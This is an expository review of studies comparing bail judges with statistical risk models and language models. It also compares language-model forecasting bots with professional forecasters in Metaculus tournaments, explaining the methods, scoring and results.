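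The stricter judges jailed 13.0 more defendants per 100 than the most lenient judges and cut missed court dates by an average of 18.7%. The model could have achieved the same cut by jailing only 6.3 more per 100. The judges' extra jailings prevented only slightly more missed dates than jailing the same number of defendants at random would have. This comparison covers only the defendants about whom judges disagree. The most lenient judges had already jailed 17 of every 100, presumably including many of the obvious risks, and the comparison does not measure how well the judges or the model handle those.

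It also shows which additional defendants the stricter judges jailed. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have found all their extra detainees among the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third came from that group, and the others were jailed while riskier people went free. A high threshold for jailing someone can't explain this, because a judge who ranks defendants correctly and then becomes stricter should start with the riskiest people not yet jailed.

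The researchers tested whether the model's apparent advantage came from lenient judges being unusually good at spotting dangers that the file omits. The model chose from a pool that these judges had already screened, so such skill would have made the pool unusually safe. The researchers trained another model only on defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, and used it to predict the behavior of those whom stricter judges had released. If the lenient judges had this skill, the stricter judges' defendants should have missed court more often than predicted, but they missed it about as often as predicted.

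### Releasing people whom judges jailed

The leniency comparison can only test the effect of jailing more people. That would suit a court that used the model only to warn judges who were about to release someone very risky. Jailing one more defendant in every 100 on the model's advice would have cut missed court dates by nearly 5%. But a court might also want to use the model to release people whom judges would jail, and the comparison can't test that, because no one knows whether jailed defendants would have missed court if released.

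For this larger change, the researchers filled in the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. They then used the model to decide every case. Under the judges, about 26 of every 100 defendants went to jail and about 11 missed court. With the same number in jail, using the model would have reduced missed dates by 24.7%, or nearly three per 100 defendants. Or the court could have kept missed dates at about 11 and jailed only about 15 of every 100 defendants, about 42% fewer.

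These are the study's best-known numbers, but they are less well supported than the leniency comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues use gang tattoos to illustrate how such numbers could be wrong. Suppose that tattoos predict missed court dates, that judges see them and jail every young defendant who has one, and that the file doesn't mention them. Then none of the young defendants whose outcomes are known has a tattoo. The researchers would assume that the jailed defendants were just as likely to appear in court, and would underestimate the harm of releasing them.

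They therefore recalculated the gains on the worst possible assumption, that every defendant jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court if released. Under that assumption, 58.3% of the reduction in missed dates remained, as did 44.2% of the reduction in jailing. Applied to the headline figures, that leaves about 14% fewer missed dates or 18% to 19% fewer people in jail. This much remains because most of the gain comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are on record.

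The researchers repeated the simulation on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties across the country between 1990 and 2009. This time the model predicted whether a defendant would either miss court or be arrested again, and its choices would have reduced such failures by 18.8%, or jailing by 24.5%. But this dataset doesn't identify the judges, so the researchers couldn't compare strict and lenient ones, and the figures depend entirely on filling in the missing outcomes.

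A good part of the machine's lead didn't require modern machine learning. The boosted trees gained 25% more than a logistic regression would have, so this much older method would have delivered about four-fifths of the improvement. The boosted trees' advantage was greatest among the riskiest defendants. The two models agreed on only 30.6% of the defendants they placed in the riskiest 1%. Among released defendants whom only the boosted trees placed in that group, 54.4% missed court, compared with 40% of those whom only the regression placed there.

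### What else a judge might want

A judge who releases someone likely to miss court may care about something other than court attendance. A model designed only to reduce missed court dates could do better than judges on that measure but worse on goals that matter more to them. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias.

Judges were not tolerating missed court dates in order to keep dangerous people in jail, as they might have done despite New York law. In the simulation, choosing whom to jail by their risk of missing a date also reduced new arrests by 11.1% and arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%. When the researchers trained a model on those three violent crimes instead, arrests for them fell by 57.3%, from 1.4% to 0.6%, and the model still did better than the judges on missed dates.

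Judges might also want to avoid making racial disparities in jail worse. A model that isn't given race can still worsen them, since other facts in the file can correlate with race. Racial or ethnic minorities made up 88.9% of the defendants jailed by the judges, and would have made up 90.1% of those jailed by the model. The researchers added a rule that the model could jail no more Black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had. The rule removed the increase and led to almost no additional missed court dates, so concern about racial balance can't account for the judges' results either.

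Judges may also have had to release people because the jail was full, a limit that didn't apply to the model's hypothetical decisions. However, holding the model to the city's actual release rate in each three-month period made little difference. Judges may also have meant to keep risky defendants in jail but set bail too low. That can't fully explain the result, because the riskiest 1% of defendants released without bail missed court 59.2% of the time.

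The study cannot test for some of the aims that judges may have. A judge may release a father so that he can keep his job or look after his children, but the New York files don't record jobs or children. Kleinberg and colleagues offer only indirect evidence on this point, from a 1981 experiment in Philadelphia. Judges there who received guidelines based on predicted risk changed their decisions to match, but people may follow official guidelines for many reasons. Anyone who thinks that judges give a lot of weight to jobs and families can therefore accept all the study's numbers and still deny that the judges were predicting badly.

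### What the judge sees and the file omits

The researchers tested whether meeting defendants gives judges an advantage by training a model, the "predicted judge," to predict judges' decisions from case files. The training data included whom the judges jailed but not who missed court, and it left out demeanor, clothing and everything else that is not on paper.

This copy of the judges did better than the judges themselves, who should have outperformed it if what they notice in the courtroom helps them. To reduce missed court dates as much as the second most lenient fifth of judges did, the copy needed to jail 4.7 more defendants per 100, compared with 6.6 for the judges and 2.8 for the model trained on outcomes. Averaging many judges' opinions can't be the only reason the copy did better, because copies of single judges, each trained on at least 5,000 cases from one judge, also beat the judges'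 actual decisions. On average, judges' departures from their own usual practice made their decisions worse.

This complicates the argument that machines do better at low-feedback tasks because they have the feedback that experts lack. The predicted judge had no feedback either, yet in the comparison with the second most lenient fifth, its consistency alone provided half of the model's saving in jail places and about a third of its extra reduction in missed court dates. The rest required data on outcomes. Kahneman and Klein's explanation, that an algorithm applies a weak cue the same way every time, therefore accounts for much of the model's lead.

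Judges were least consistent with high-risk defendants, where inconsistency did the most damage. They jailed some and treated others with similar predicted risk as if they were safe. They treated low-risk defendants much alike and released over 90% of them.

### Biased records

Arrests depend partly on where the police patrol, so a model trained to predict arrests partly learns to predict policing. Scoring the comparison on arrests would unfairly favor the model, because the judge was trying to predict behavior rather than arrests. This is a serious problem for the national results, which count new arrests as failures. It matters less for the main New York results, because the court itself records who fails to appear.

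Past arrests are still among the model's inputs. If the police arrest people more readily in one neighborhood, a long record from there is weaker evidence of a person's risk, and a model that doesn't account for this will overestimate it. Judges read the same records, so they don't avoid the problem. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) also attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between white and Black defendants in New York City to judges releasing defendants of equal risk at different rates depending on race.

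### From simulation to courtroom

All these gains assume that the model's advice decides the case. In practice a judge could overrule it. Kleinberg and colleagues say that only trials could show the actual effect, which might be smaller or larger depending on how well judges choose when to overrule the model.

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) discuss an algorithm that the University of Chicago Crime Lab has since built for New York City. Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention* reports a finding that judges are more likely to ignore a recommendation to release when the defendant is Black. If judges ignore its recommendations, a tool that predicts better than they do may not improve the court's decisions.

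### Testing judges one at a time

The New York comparison pools judges. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan (2022) argues that pooling requires strong assumptions. All judges must weigh jail against missed court dates in the same way, apply that weighting to every defendant, and have equally good private information. Otherwise, apparent prediction mistakes might reflect differences in values or knowledge. Rambachan's test examines each judge separately and makes none of these assumptions.

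The test is whether any reasonable preferences, combined with any private information, could explain a judge's decisions. A judge who predicts accurately will release defendants below some risk threshold and jail those above it. So in any group, however defined, the released defendants must have an average risk no higher than the threshold, and the jailed ones an average risk no lower. If the released members of one group are riskier on average than the jailed members of another, the judge has ranked people wrongly.

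No one can observe whether jailed defendants would have missed court, but other judges' cases can limit how many would have. Suppose a strict judge sees 100 defendants who have never missed court before. She releases 60, of whom six miss court, and jails 40. A lenient judge with 100 similar defendants releases 90, of whom nine miss court. Even if all ten defendants the lenient judge jailed would have missed court, the total would be 19 in 100. The strict judge's 100 defendants should also include at most 19 who would miss court, and she released six of them. So at most 13 of the 40 she jailed, or 32.5%, would have missed court.

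Now suppose that this judge also releases some defendants with a history of missed dates, and that 45% of them miss court again. She is releasing people with an average risk of 45% while jailing people with an average risk of at most 32.5%. If she jailed some of the first group and released the same number from the second, she could prevent missed dates without jailing more people. No risk threshold justifies her choices, and neither does private information, since the averages already reflect whatever she knew.

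In Rambachan's notation, a judge passes if max *μ*₁(*x*₀, *x*₁) ≤ min *μ̄*₀(*x*₀, *x*₁) for every value of *x*₀. Here *μ*₁ is the rate of missed dates among the released members of a group, and *μ̄*₀ is the highest possible rate among the jailed members. The characteristics in *x*₀, such as race, may affect what the judge wants, while those in *x*₁, such as past missed dates, may matter only as evidence of risk. Because the judge may have a different threshold for each value of *x*₀, holding Black defendants to a stricter standard doesn't in itself fail the test, although it may well be illegal.

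The result depends on where one draws the line between the two kinds of characteristic. If every fact in the file may affect what the judge wants, almost any pattern of decisions is consistent with perfect prediction, because the judge could have a different threshold for each kind of defendant. The same is true if jailed defendants might have done anything if released. Rambachan proves that no test can find a mistake without ruling out some preferences and putting some limit on these missing outcomes. Better data would therefore not settle the dispute over judges' other aims, because someone has to decide which aims count.

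*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024) found that at least 20% of New York City judges failed the test under a range of such assumptions. These judges responded too little to the difference between low-risk and high-risk defendants, and their mistakes were concentrated at the two ends of the risk scale. The figure is a minimum because the test resolves every uncertainty about the people they jailed in the judges' favor. Some combination of values and knowledge could explain the decisions of the other 80%, but that doesn't show that they predict well. The result is not an independent replication, because it covers the same city and years as the original study and Jens Ludwig worked on both.

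Rambachan then estimated what would happen if an algorithm took over from the judges who had failed, combining missed dates and jailing into one score and assuming the worst about unknown outcomes. Handing over only the decisions at the two ends of the risk scale never made the score worse, and improved it by up to 20%. Handing over every decision had mixed effects, and lowered the score by up to 25% for some ways of weighing jail against missed dates. The algorithm might not really have done so badly, since the worst case may be far from the truth. But the case for replacing judges altogether depends on assumptions about jailed defendants that aren't needed to justify correcting the judges' clearest mistakes.

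### What "outperforms" means for bail

In New York, a model predicts better than judges if it would release as many defendants as they do and fewer of them would miss court. There is good evidence that a model can do this, at least for judges as a group and for the defendants on whom judges disagree. But this is only about ranking people by one kind of risk, and whether a court's decisions were wrong also depends on what the court was trying to achieve.

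The study included no laypeople, so it can't show how wide the range of human performance is in bail decisions, but its method could be used to find out. Researchers could give untrained people the files of defendants whom lenient judges had released, ask them to pick out the riskiest, and count how many missed court dates jailing those defendants would have prevented. The result could be compared with those for random jailing (about 8%), the second most lenient fifth of judges (9.9%) and the model (20.1%). If experts barely outperform novices, laypeople should score close to the judges. They might even score higher, because they wouldn't have the courtroom impressions that seem to have misled judges, and participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment ranked defendants about as well as a regression model when they read only a few relevant facts.

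The judges are also weak predictors, so a model can outperform them and still be wrong often. Among the released defendants the model placed in the riskiest 1%, almost 44% came to court as required, and a judge who followed the model's advice and jailed the whole group would have jailed them too.

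## How many of the experts are overtaken

The New York model beat the city's judges as a group, but some judges could still do better than the model, and the group result doesn't show how many. The argument that machines overtake the whole range of human experts at once in low-feedback tasks depends on that number.

The share of experts a machine outperforms is a different measure from the size of its lead over their average. Suppose that judges' accuracy is spread evenly from 60% to 66% in one court and from 50% to 76% in another. The average is 63% in both.

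| Model's accuracy | Lead over the average judge | Share passed, judges at 60–66% | Share passed, judges at 50–76% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 65% | 2 points | 83% | 58% |
| 67% | 4 points | 100% | 65% |

In the first court, the model is 65% accurate and beats five out of six judges, but replacing an average judge with it would correct only two decisions in every hundred. In the second court, the model also leads the average judge by two percentage points, but 42% of the judges are more accurate than it is.

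### Overriding a risk tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated both measures for 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges there see a risk tool's scores before they decide. The tool adds up points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges, and converts them into two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detaining everyone with the highest arrest score, about 16% of defendants. Judges released 54% of these defendants and detained 12% of those the tool recommended releasing.

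A judge may override the tool because she wants to release more people or because she disagrees about who is risky. Only the second reason involves prediction, so the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. Suppose a judge releases 80% of defendants, and 16% of those released miss court or get arrested. If that rate would have been 14% for the 80% with the lowest risk scores, her overrides raised it by two percentage points. The study's notation for this difference is *M*ⱼ − *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎, the judge's misconduct rate minus the tool's. The difference is zero for a judge who is more lenient than the tool but ranks defendants the same way.

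The tool would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so part of *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is missing. To estimate it, the researchers used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as Kleinberg and colleagues had in New York. For each of a series of risk scores, they took all defendants at or below that score and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. Then they drew a line through each set of 62 points and extended it to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing.

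On this estimate, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. The share of judges who did worse was almost the same when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, and it was at least 74% in every group of defendants they examined. Angelova and colleagues reported the same 90% in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

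They also found that 69% of the judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. This is harder to believe. Judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those misbehaved. Extending the line gives an estimated misbehavior rate of 14.7% if everyone had been released. Both figures can be right only if about 9% of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved, which would mean that judges were, on average, jailing safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point. If the true figure were two points higher, the rate for jailed defendants would be about 21%, and the judges would be better than chance.

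The 90% also depends on the line, though less heavily. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87% of judges still did worse than the tool. If they had not used the random assignment, the share could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%.

These judges could see the tool's scores, so the study measures what judges add to a tool rather than how well they predict without one. Some of the judges who beat the tool might not have done so without its scores.

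### Luck and the spread of skill

The average judge in the study released about 500 defendants. If all 62 judges had been equally good, chance would still have given their misconduct rates a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. A judge who ranked above 90% of colleagues would then have had a misconduct rate about four points lower than one who ranked above only 10%. The actual gap was 6.6 points.

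The total variance is the sum of the variance due to skill and the variance due to luck, so a rough correction is to subtract the luck variance from the total. A gap of 6.6 points corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.6, and luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.6. Removing luck leaves √(2.6² − 1.6²), or about 2.0, which corresponds to a real gap of about five points.

Luck widens the spread of judges' records, which makes the tool appear to outperform fewer judges than it does. If judges' results follow a bell curve centered 2.4 points worse than the tool, about 18% of them are ahead of it when the standard deviation is 2.6, but only 12% when it is 2.0. Angelova and colleagues corrected for luck judge by judge to reach their 10%. They estimated the bell curve of true skill and combined it with each judge's record, giving short records less weight. They then averaged the judges'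 probabilities of being worse than the tool, instead of counting the records on each side. With the rough figures above, a judge whose record is one point better than the tool's still has about a 60% chance of being worse than it.

The differences between judges also lasted. For the 54 judges with enough cases, the researchers used each judge's performance relative to the tool in the first half of their cases to predict it in the second half. When they predicted that one judge would do one point worse than another, that judge did about 0.7 points worse.

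The real gap between a judge near the top and one near the bottom is about twice the tool's lead over the average judge, so passing the last few judges takes a large further improvement. On the same bell curve, a tool that only equals the average judge does better than half of them, and one that is 2.4 points better than average beats nearly nine in ten. Beating 99 in 100 would take about 2.3 points more. When the researchers replaced the city's tool with boosted trees like those in the New York study, misconduct fell by a further 0.4 points and the share of judges who did worse than the tool rose from 90% to 95%.

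### The judges who beat the tool

The better judges were no more experienced than the rest, which suggests that judges don't learn to predict by doing the job. How often they overrode the tool didn't matter either, nor did having a law degree or having worked as a prosecutor. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that result was barely statistically significant, and it was one of eight characteristics the researchers tested.

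Experience on the bench seems to teach judges little about prediction, as the argument's first premise says. But a few judges predict much better than the rest for some reason other than experience, which undermines the premise's claim that judges' skill falls within a narrow range.

The better group includes every judge whose probability of being worse than the tool was below 90%, so some members probably are worse. As a group, they still had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the tool's, while the other judges' rate was 3.5 points above it. Part of the 1.5 points may be luck, because judges were placed in this group based on their good records.

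Both groups treated the facts that the tool uses in much the same way. To see what else they relied on, the researchers trained a model of each group to predict its decisions from those facts alone. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as judges had in New York, but the better judges did better than theirs because something outside the tool's data was helping them.

The defendant's manner in court probably didn't sway the judges, because judges in this city usually decide before the hearing, which takes place by video and lasts less than five minutes. They work from a written report that includes details the tool ignores. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone or an out-of-state address, though neither fact helped much in predicting misconduct. They were also more willing than the better judges to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people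 about whom a pretrial officer had noted a specific danger, though both facts predicted misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the better ones to mental health, drug use and money.

The weaker judges also reacted to events that gave them almost no useful information, in what Hogarth would call a wicked environment. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while free awaiting trial, usually after a different judge had released them. Over the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer unrelated defendants, while the better judges' release rate hardly changed.

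The better judges ordered supervision, or drug and alcohol conditions, considerably more often than the weaker judges, who more often set money bail. If supervision and treatment make people behave better, some of the better judges' advantage comes from managing defendants rather than from better predictions about whom to release.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

An experiment can test a risk score without extrapolating. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) described the first randomized trial of a modern risk score in a criminal court. The trial enrolled cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which American courts use widely and which draws on a defendant's age and criminal history. The PSA leads to a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature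 bond (release on a signed promise to return). A clerk numbered the cases as they came in, and the judge saw the PSA only for even-numbered cases. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defense about the defendant's job and family.

The latest analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled. It counts two kinds of mistake: a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again, and cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly, but random assignment shows whether the PSA changed how often it happened, as the counts in the 2020 paper illustrate.

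The share of defendants who received a signature bond and weren't arrested again was 52.4% without the PSA (494 of 943) and 53.1% with it (503 of 948). On average, both groups contain the same share of people who wouldn't be arrested again if released, so this increase of 0.7 percentage points means that unnecessary bail fell by 0.7 points, whatever its initial rate. The share of defendants who received a signature bond and were arrested again fell by 1.1 points.

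Overall, the mistake rate was slightly under two points lower, but the margin of error on these raw counts is about seven points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant effect, using updated data and a more careful method. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe the trial as reasonably powered and infer that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. That seems too strong for an interim result whose margin of error includes both a useful gain and real harm.

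One reason for the small effect is that the PSA rarely changed the judge's decisions. The judge and the PSA agreed in 70% of cases when the judge couldn't see the PSA and in 75% when the judge could. Recommendations can have more influence elsewhere. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, perhaps because they changed the consequences for judges of certain decisions. Advice that works this way could change many decisions without improving anyone's predictions.

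The researchers also asked what would have happened if the PSA had decided alone. The outcome is on record for anyone the judge released, but where the PSA would have released someone for whom the judge set bail, the researchers allowed for every possible outcome. The PSA would have set cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with 25% for the unaided judge. It would have set bail unnecessarily significantly more often, without significantly reducing the number of people released without bail who should have had it set.

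Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judge, but this depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against releases that end in an arrest. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail counts at least 1.78 times as much as such a release. If the two count equally, the overall result is ambiguous. The researchers tried weights from a hundredth to a hundred, and the PSA was never clearly better.

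### Why the score did so poorly

In New York a model outperformed the judges, but in Wisconsin the PSA score, if anything, performed worse than a judge. The New York model was trained on hundreds of thousands of the city's own cases, while the PSA adds up a few points by a fixed formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that results like these may depend on which tool the researchers tested.

Simplicity can't be the whole explanation, because the mid-Atlantic tool is also a points system and it beat most of the judges. The PSA doesn't clearly rank people worse, either. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, a range that includes the New York model's 0.707. Local fit may matter more. The mid-Atlantic city developed and tested its tool on its own defendants. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) describes research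 in which models short enough to print on one page matched complex ones in Florida and Kentucky, but recidivism models performed poorly when moved from one place to another.

The cut-off probably matters most. In New York and the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers made the machine release as many people as the judges did. In Wisconsin, the PSA used its own threshold and set bail for 11 more people in every hundred than the judge did. When the two kinds of mistake count equally, each extra bail decision adds to the expected error unless the defendant was more likely than not to be arrested again, and only about a quarter were. A score could therefore rank people better than the judge and still lead to more mistakes, just as Ruth ranked the five defendants in the example better than Sam but made more mistakes. A fairer test of prediction would allow the PSA only as many bail decisions as the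 judge made.

The studies also measured different outcomes: missed court dates in New York and new arrests in the main Wisconsin results. This difference probably explains less, because Ben-Michael and colleagues' October 2024 draft reported that the PSA was also too harsh on missed court dates and violent crime.

Finally, the Wisconsin judge may have been unusually good. The analysis refers to "the judge" and doesn't compare judges, so it can estimate this judge's lead over the risk tool but not the share of judges who would beat it. If one judge in ten can beat a risk tool, a trial in a single county could easily have involved one of them.

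The trial's results are consistent with Rambachan's finding for New York that an algorithm is most useful at the extremes of the risk scale. In Wisconsin, the best rule the researchers found was to follow the PSA only when its scores for missed court dates and new arrests were high and it also flagged a risk of violence. This rule's guaranteed improvement was less than half a percentage point.

### Language models as judges of risk

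Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open-source language model, and asked it to choose between bail and release. It chose unnecessary bail significantly more often than the judge did, overall and in every group of defendants, and generally made no fewer mistaken releases.

This is weak evidence about today's language models. Llama 3 was already in the 2024 draft, and current models are far more capable. Llama 3 also had no record of how Dane County's cases had ended. The argument's second premise is about machines trained on recorded outcomes, and an off-the-shelf language model is closer to the participants in Lin and colleagues' study who received no feedback. A newer model might reason better about each file and still not know how often people in Dane County are arrested again.

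Two other studies tested whether such models help to predict reoffending. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested whether a model's general knowledge of crime would help to predict which defendants reoffend. The model's predictions added nothing to the facts already on record. Those facts hardly predicted reoffending either, so there may have been little to find. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used AI to measure the language of written exchanges in a low-security correctional facility. These measures did help to predict who would reoffend, while the few other recorded facts were nearly useless. Neither study compared its model with a judge, but a language model may be more useful to a court for reading documents that no points system can use than for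 its general knowledge of crime.

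## Language-model forecasters against professionals in live tournaments

Llama 3 had only a few facts about each defendant in the Wisconsin study, but the language models that compete in forecasting tournaments can look up almost anything. A developer puts the model inside a scaffold, a program that searches for information, runs the model several times and combines the answers. The bot then submits its forecasts without human help. Since 2024, Metaculus has compared such bots with professional forecasters on questions about future events. The latest result is the statistical tie of summer 2026.

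### How a forecasting bot works

One question in the spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file to sell shares to the public before March 15. The simplest bots answering such questions were Metaculus' own, which follow a fixed procedure, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Each bot searches the internet and puts a summary of the news into a prompt of about 30 lines, together with the exact conditions for a "yes". The prompt contains instructions for the model to write down how much time is left, what the answer will be if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome, and then to give a probability. It also includes the advice that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. The bot runs the prompt five times and submits a combination of the five answers.

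The bots that win tournaments do more at each step. According to its developer, GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several searches in parallel using the news service AskNews, Perplexity's research models, and GPT-5 with web search. It also takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question, and a model reads them. For a question about a quantity, such as the price of gasoline, it builds a probability distribution. Then it checks its forecasts against the platform's rules and combines the results of several runs.

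Some bots also break a question into smaller ones. For the share sale, a bot might check whether the company has hired banks and how long similar companies took to file after hiring them. It would then use the usual delay as its starting base rate. Panshul42, the developer of the bot that won in the second quarter of 2025, told Metaculus that the bot writes two kinds of report, one on how often such events have happened and one on what is particular to the present case. The bot then takes five forecasts from three models.

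Combining forecasts limits the effect of one bad answer, but it helps less when every run makes the same mistake, as the participants judging Florida defendants tended to. The developer of nostreambot, the best open-source bot of spring 2026, therefore added Grok, whose forecasts differ more from those of the other models.

The last step is to adjust the probability. If events that a bot called 80% likely have happened 89% of the time, the developer can correct the next forecast with a method called Platt scaling. It fits two numbers, *a* and *b*, to questions whose answers are known, and converts each forecast *p* into a new forecast *q*:

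ln[*q*/(1 − *q*)] = *a* + *b* ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)]

With *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.5, a forecast of 80% becomes 89%, and a forecast of 50% does not change. In Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 analyses, this adjustment improved the bots' Brier scores by an average of 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The gain is small, but it comes from a record of how earlier predictions turned out, a kind of feedback that bail judges lack.

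It is hard to tell which of these steps matter most. Metaculus surveys the developers after each tournament and correlates their methods with their bots' scores. Among the fall 2025 prize winners, bots tended to score higher if they calculated base rates rigorously (a correlation of 0.38) or kept their forecasts away from 0% and 100% (0.48). In the spring 2026 survey, which covered about 40 bots, both correlations were close to zero. None of the 33 features in that survey correlated significantly with performance after correction for the number of tests.

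The evidence is better for the value of the scaffold as a whole, which Metaculus estimates at about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In fall 2025, the top five bots with scaffolds beat a plain bot running the same model by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered. Plain bots had been gaining about 0.9 points a month as new models came out, so the advantage was worth about six to twelve months. This estimate may be too high, because the top five in any large field have usually had some luck. It may also be too low, because the plain bot already searched the news and averaged five runs, so the comparison leaves out whatever those steps contribute. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), Alexander puts general-purpose models about six months behind the specialized systems.

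In the first half of 2025, the scaffold hardly seemed to matter. One of Metaculus's own plain bots came first in the first quarter, and another came second of 96 in the next. Its best plain bot finished only 14th of 134 that fall and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. One reason for the drop is that few developers had paid for the strongest model in early 2025, so a plain bot that used it could beat an elaborate one that didn't. By fall, 34 of the 39 developers who answered the survey were using a leading model, and differences between scaffolds started to show. Metaculus also thinks that scaffolds help newer models more.

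### The same questions for both sides

Testing a bot on old questions is easy but unreliable, because the model may have read about the outcome during training or a search may turn up an article written after the event. Metaculus distrusts several claims of human-level forecasting for this reason. In one, by Phan and colleagues, a bot had a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 old Metaculus questions, against 0.0952 for the human crowd (lower is better). The bot's forecasts had been adjusted with Platt scaling, but the crowd's had not. Without the adjustment, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. An informal check on a different set of questions failed to reproduce the result.

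Metaculus runs a series of tournaments, now called FutureEval, on events that haven't happened yet. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions, and ten Pro forecasters answered 99 of the same questions. Metaculus selects its Pros for their records on the platform and for explaining their reasoning clearly. It picked the shared questions at random from each week's list, with some limits to space them out. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period, and neither side could see the other's forecasts. The timing slightly favored the bots, because a Pro who answered on the first day and didn't update the forecast was relying on older news.

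Metaculus then combines each side into a team. The Pro team has all ten Pros, and the bot team has the ten bots that scored best on the questions the Pros didn't answer. Choosing the bots by their scores on the shared questions would have been unfair to the Pros, since some bots would have made the team by being lucky on those questions. On a yes-or-no question, a team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

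The head-to-head score for such a question is 100 × ln(*b*/*h*), where *b* and *h* are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to the actual outcome. One spring question was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026, and the answer was yes. If the bots had given yes a 60% probability and the Pros 75%, the bots would have scored 100 × ln(0.60/0.75), or −22. If the answer had been no, the bots would have scored 100 × ln(0.40/0.25), or +47, with the same forecasts.

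Metaculus averages these scores over all the shared questions. An average of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 82% as much probability as the Pros did, and an average of −1.25 means about 99%. The score only compares the two teams with each other, so a tie at zero could mean that both forecast well or that both forecast badly.

The logarithm is also why developers keep forecasts away from 0% and 100%. If the Pros forecast 98% and a bot team forecasts 99.9%, the bots gain two points if the event happens and lose 300 if it doesn't. Over 99 questions, one such miss would lower the average by three points.

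### Six seasons of results

Metaculus has published six comparisons. The latest comes from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Negative scores mean that the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
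| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer interval is calculated from Wilson's *p*-value of 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of 0.26 points or more in either direction would occur by chance about 93.5% of the time. That implies a margin of error of a little over six points, wider than in spring, although the summer result is closer to zero. Wilson found no significant change between the two results (*p* = 0.784).

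The table has no score between the second quarter of 2025 and January 2026 because Metaculus's fall 2025 bot tournament didn't include a Pro comparison. The bots gained almost 19 points on the Pros in that time. The intervals before and after the gap don't overlap, so chance is a poor explanation, but it's unclear from the scores whether the improvement came gradually or with one generation of models.

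A change in the mix of questions explains very little of the improvement. Spring 2026 had fewer multiple-choice questions, on which bots had done especially badly in the second quarter of 2025. But if the bots had scored the same on each type of question as they did then, the new mix would have raised their overall score only from −20 to about −18.7. They improved on every type, from −14.8 to −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, from −32.9 to −5.0 on multiple choice, and from −23.2 to +3.5 on numeric questions, though some of these averages are based on very few questions.

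Numeric questions gave bots an advantage unrelated to forecasting. When the answer could only be a whole number, such as how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, some developers put all the probability on whole numbers. Pros couldn't do this because they entered their forecasts by drawing a curve on a screen. Metaculus changed the format of those questions once it noticed.

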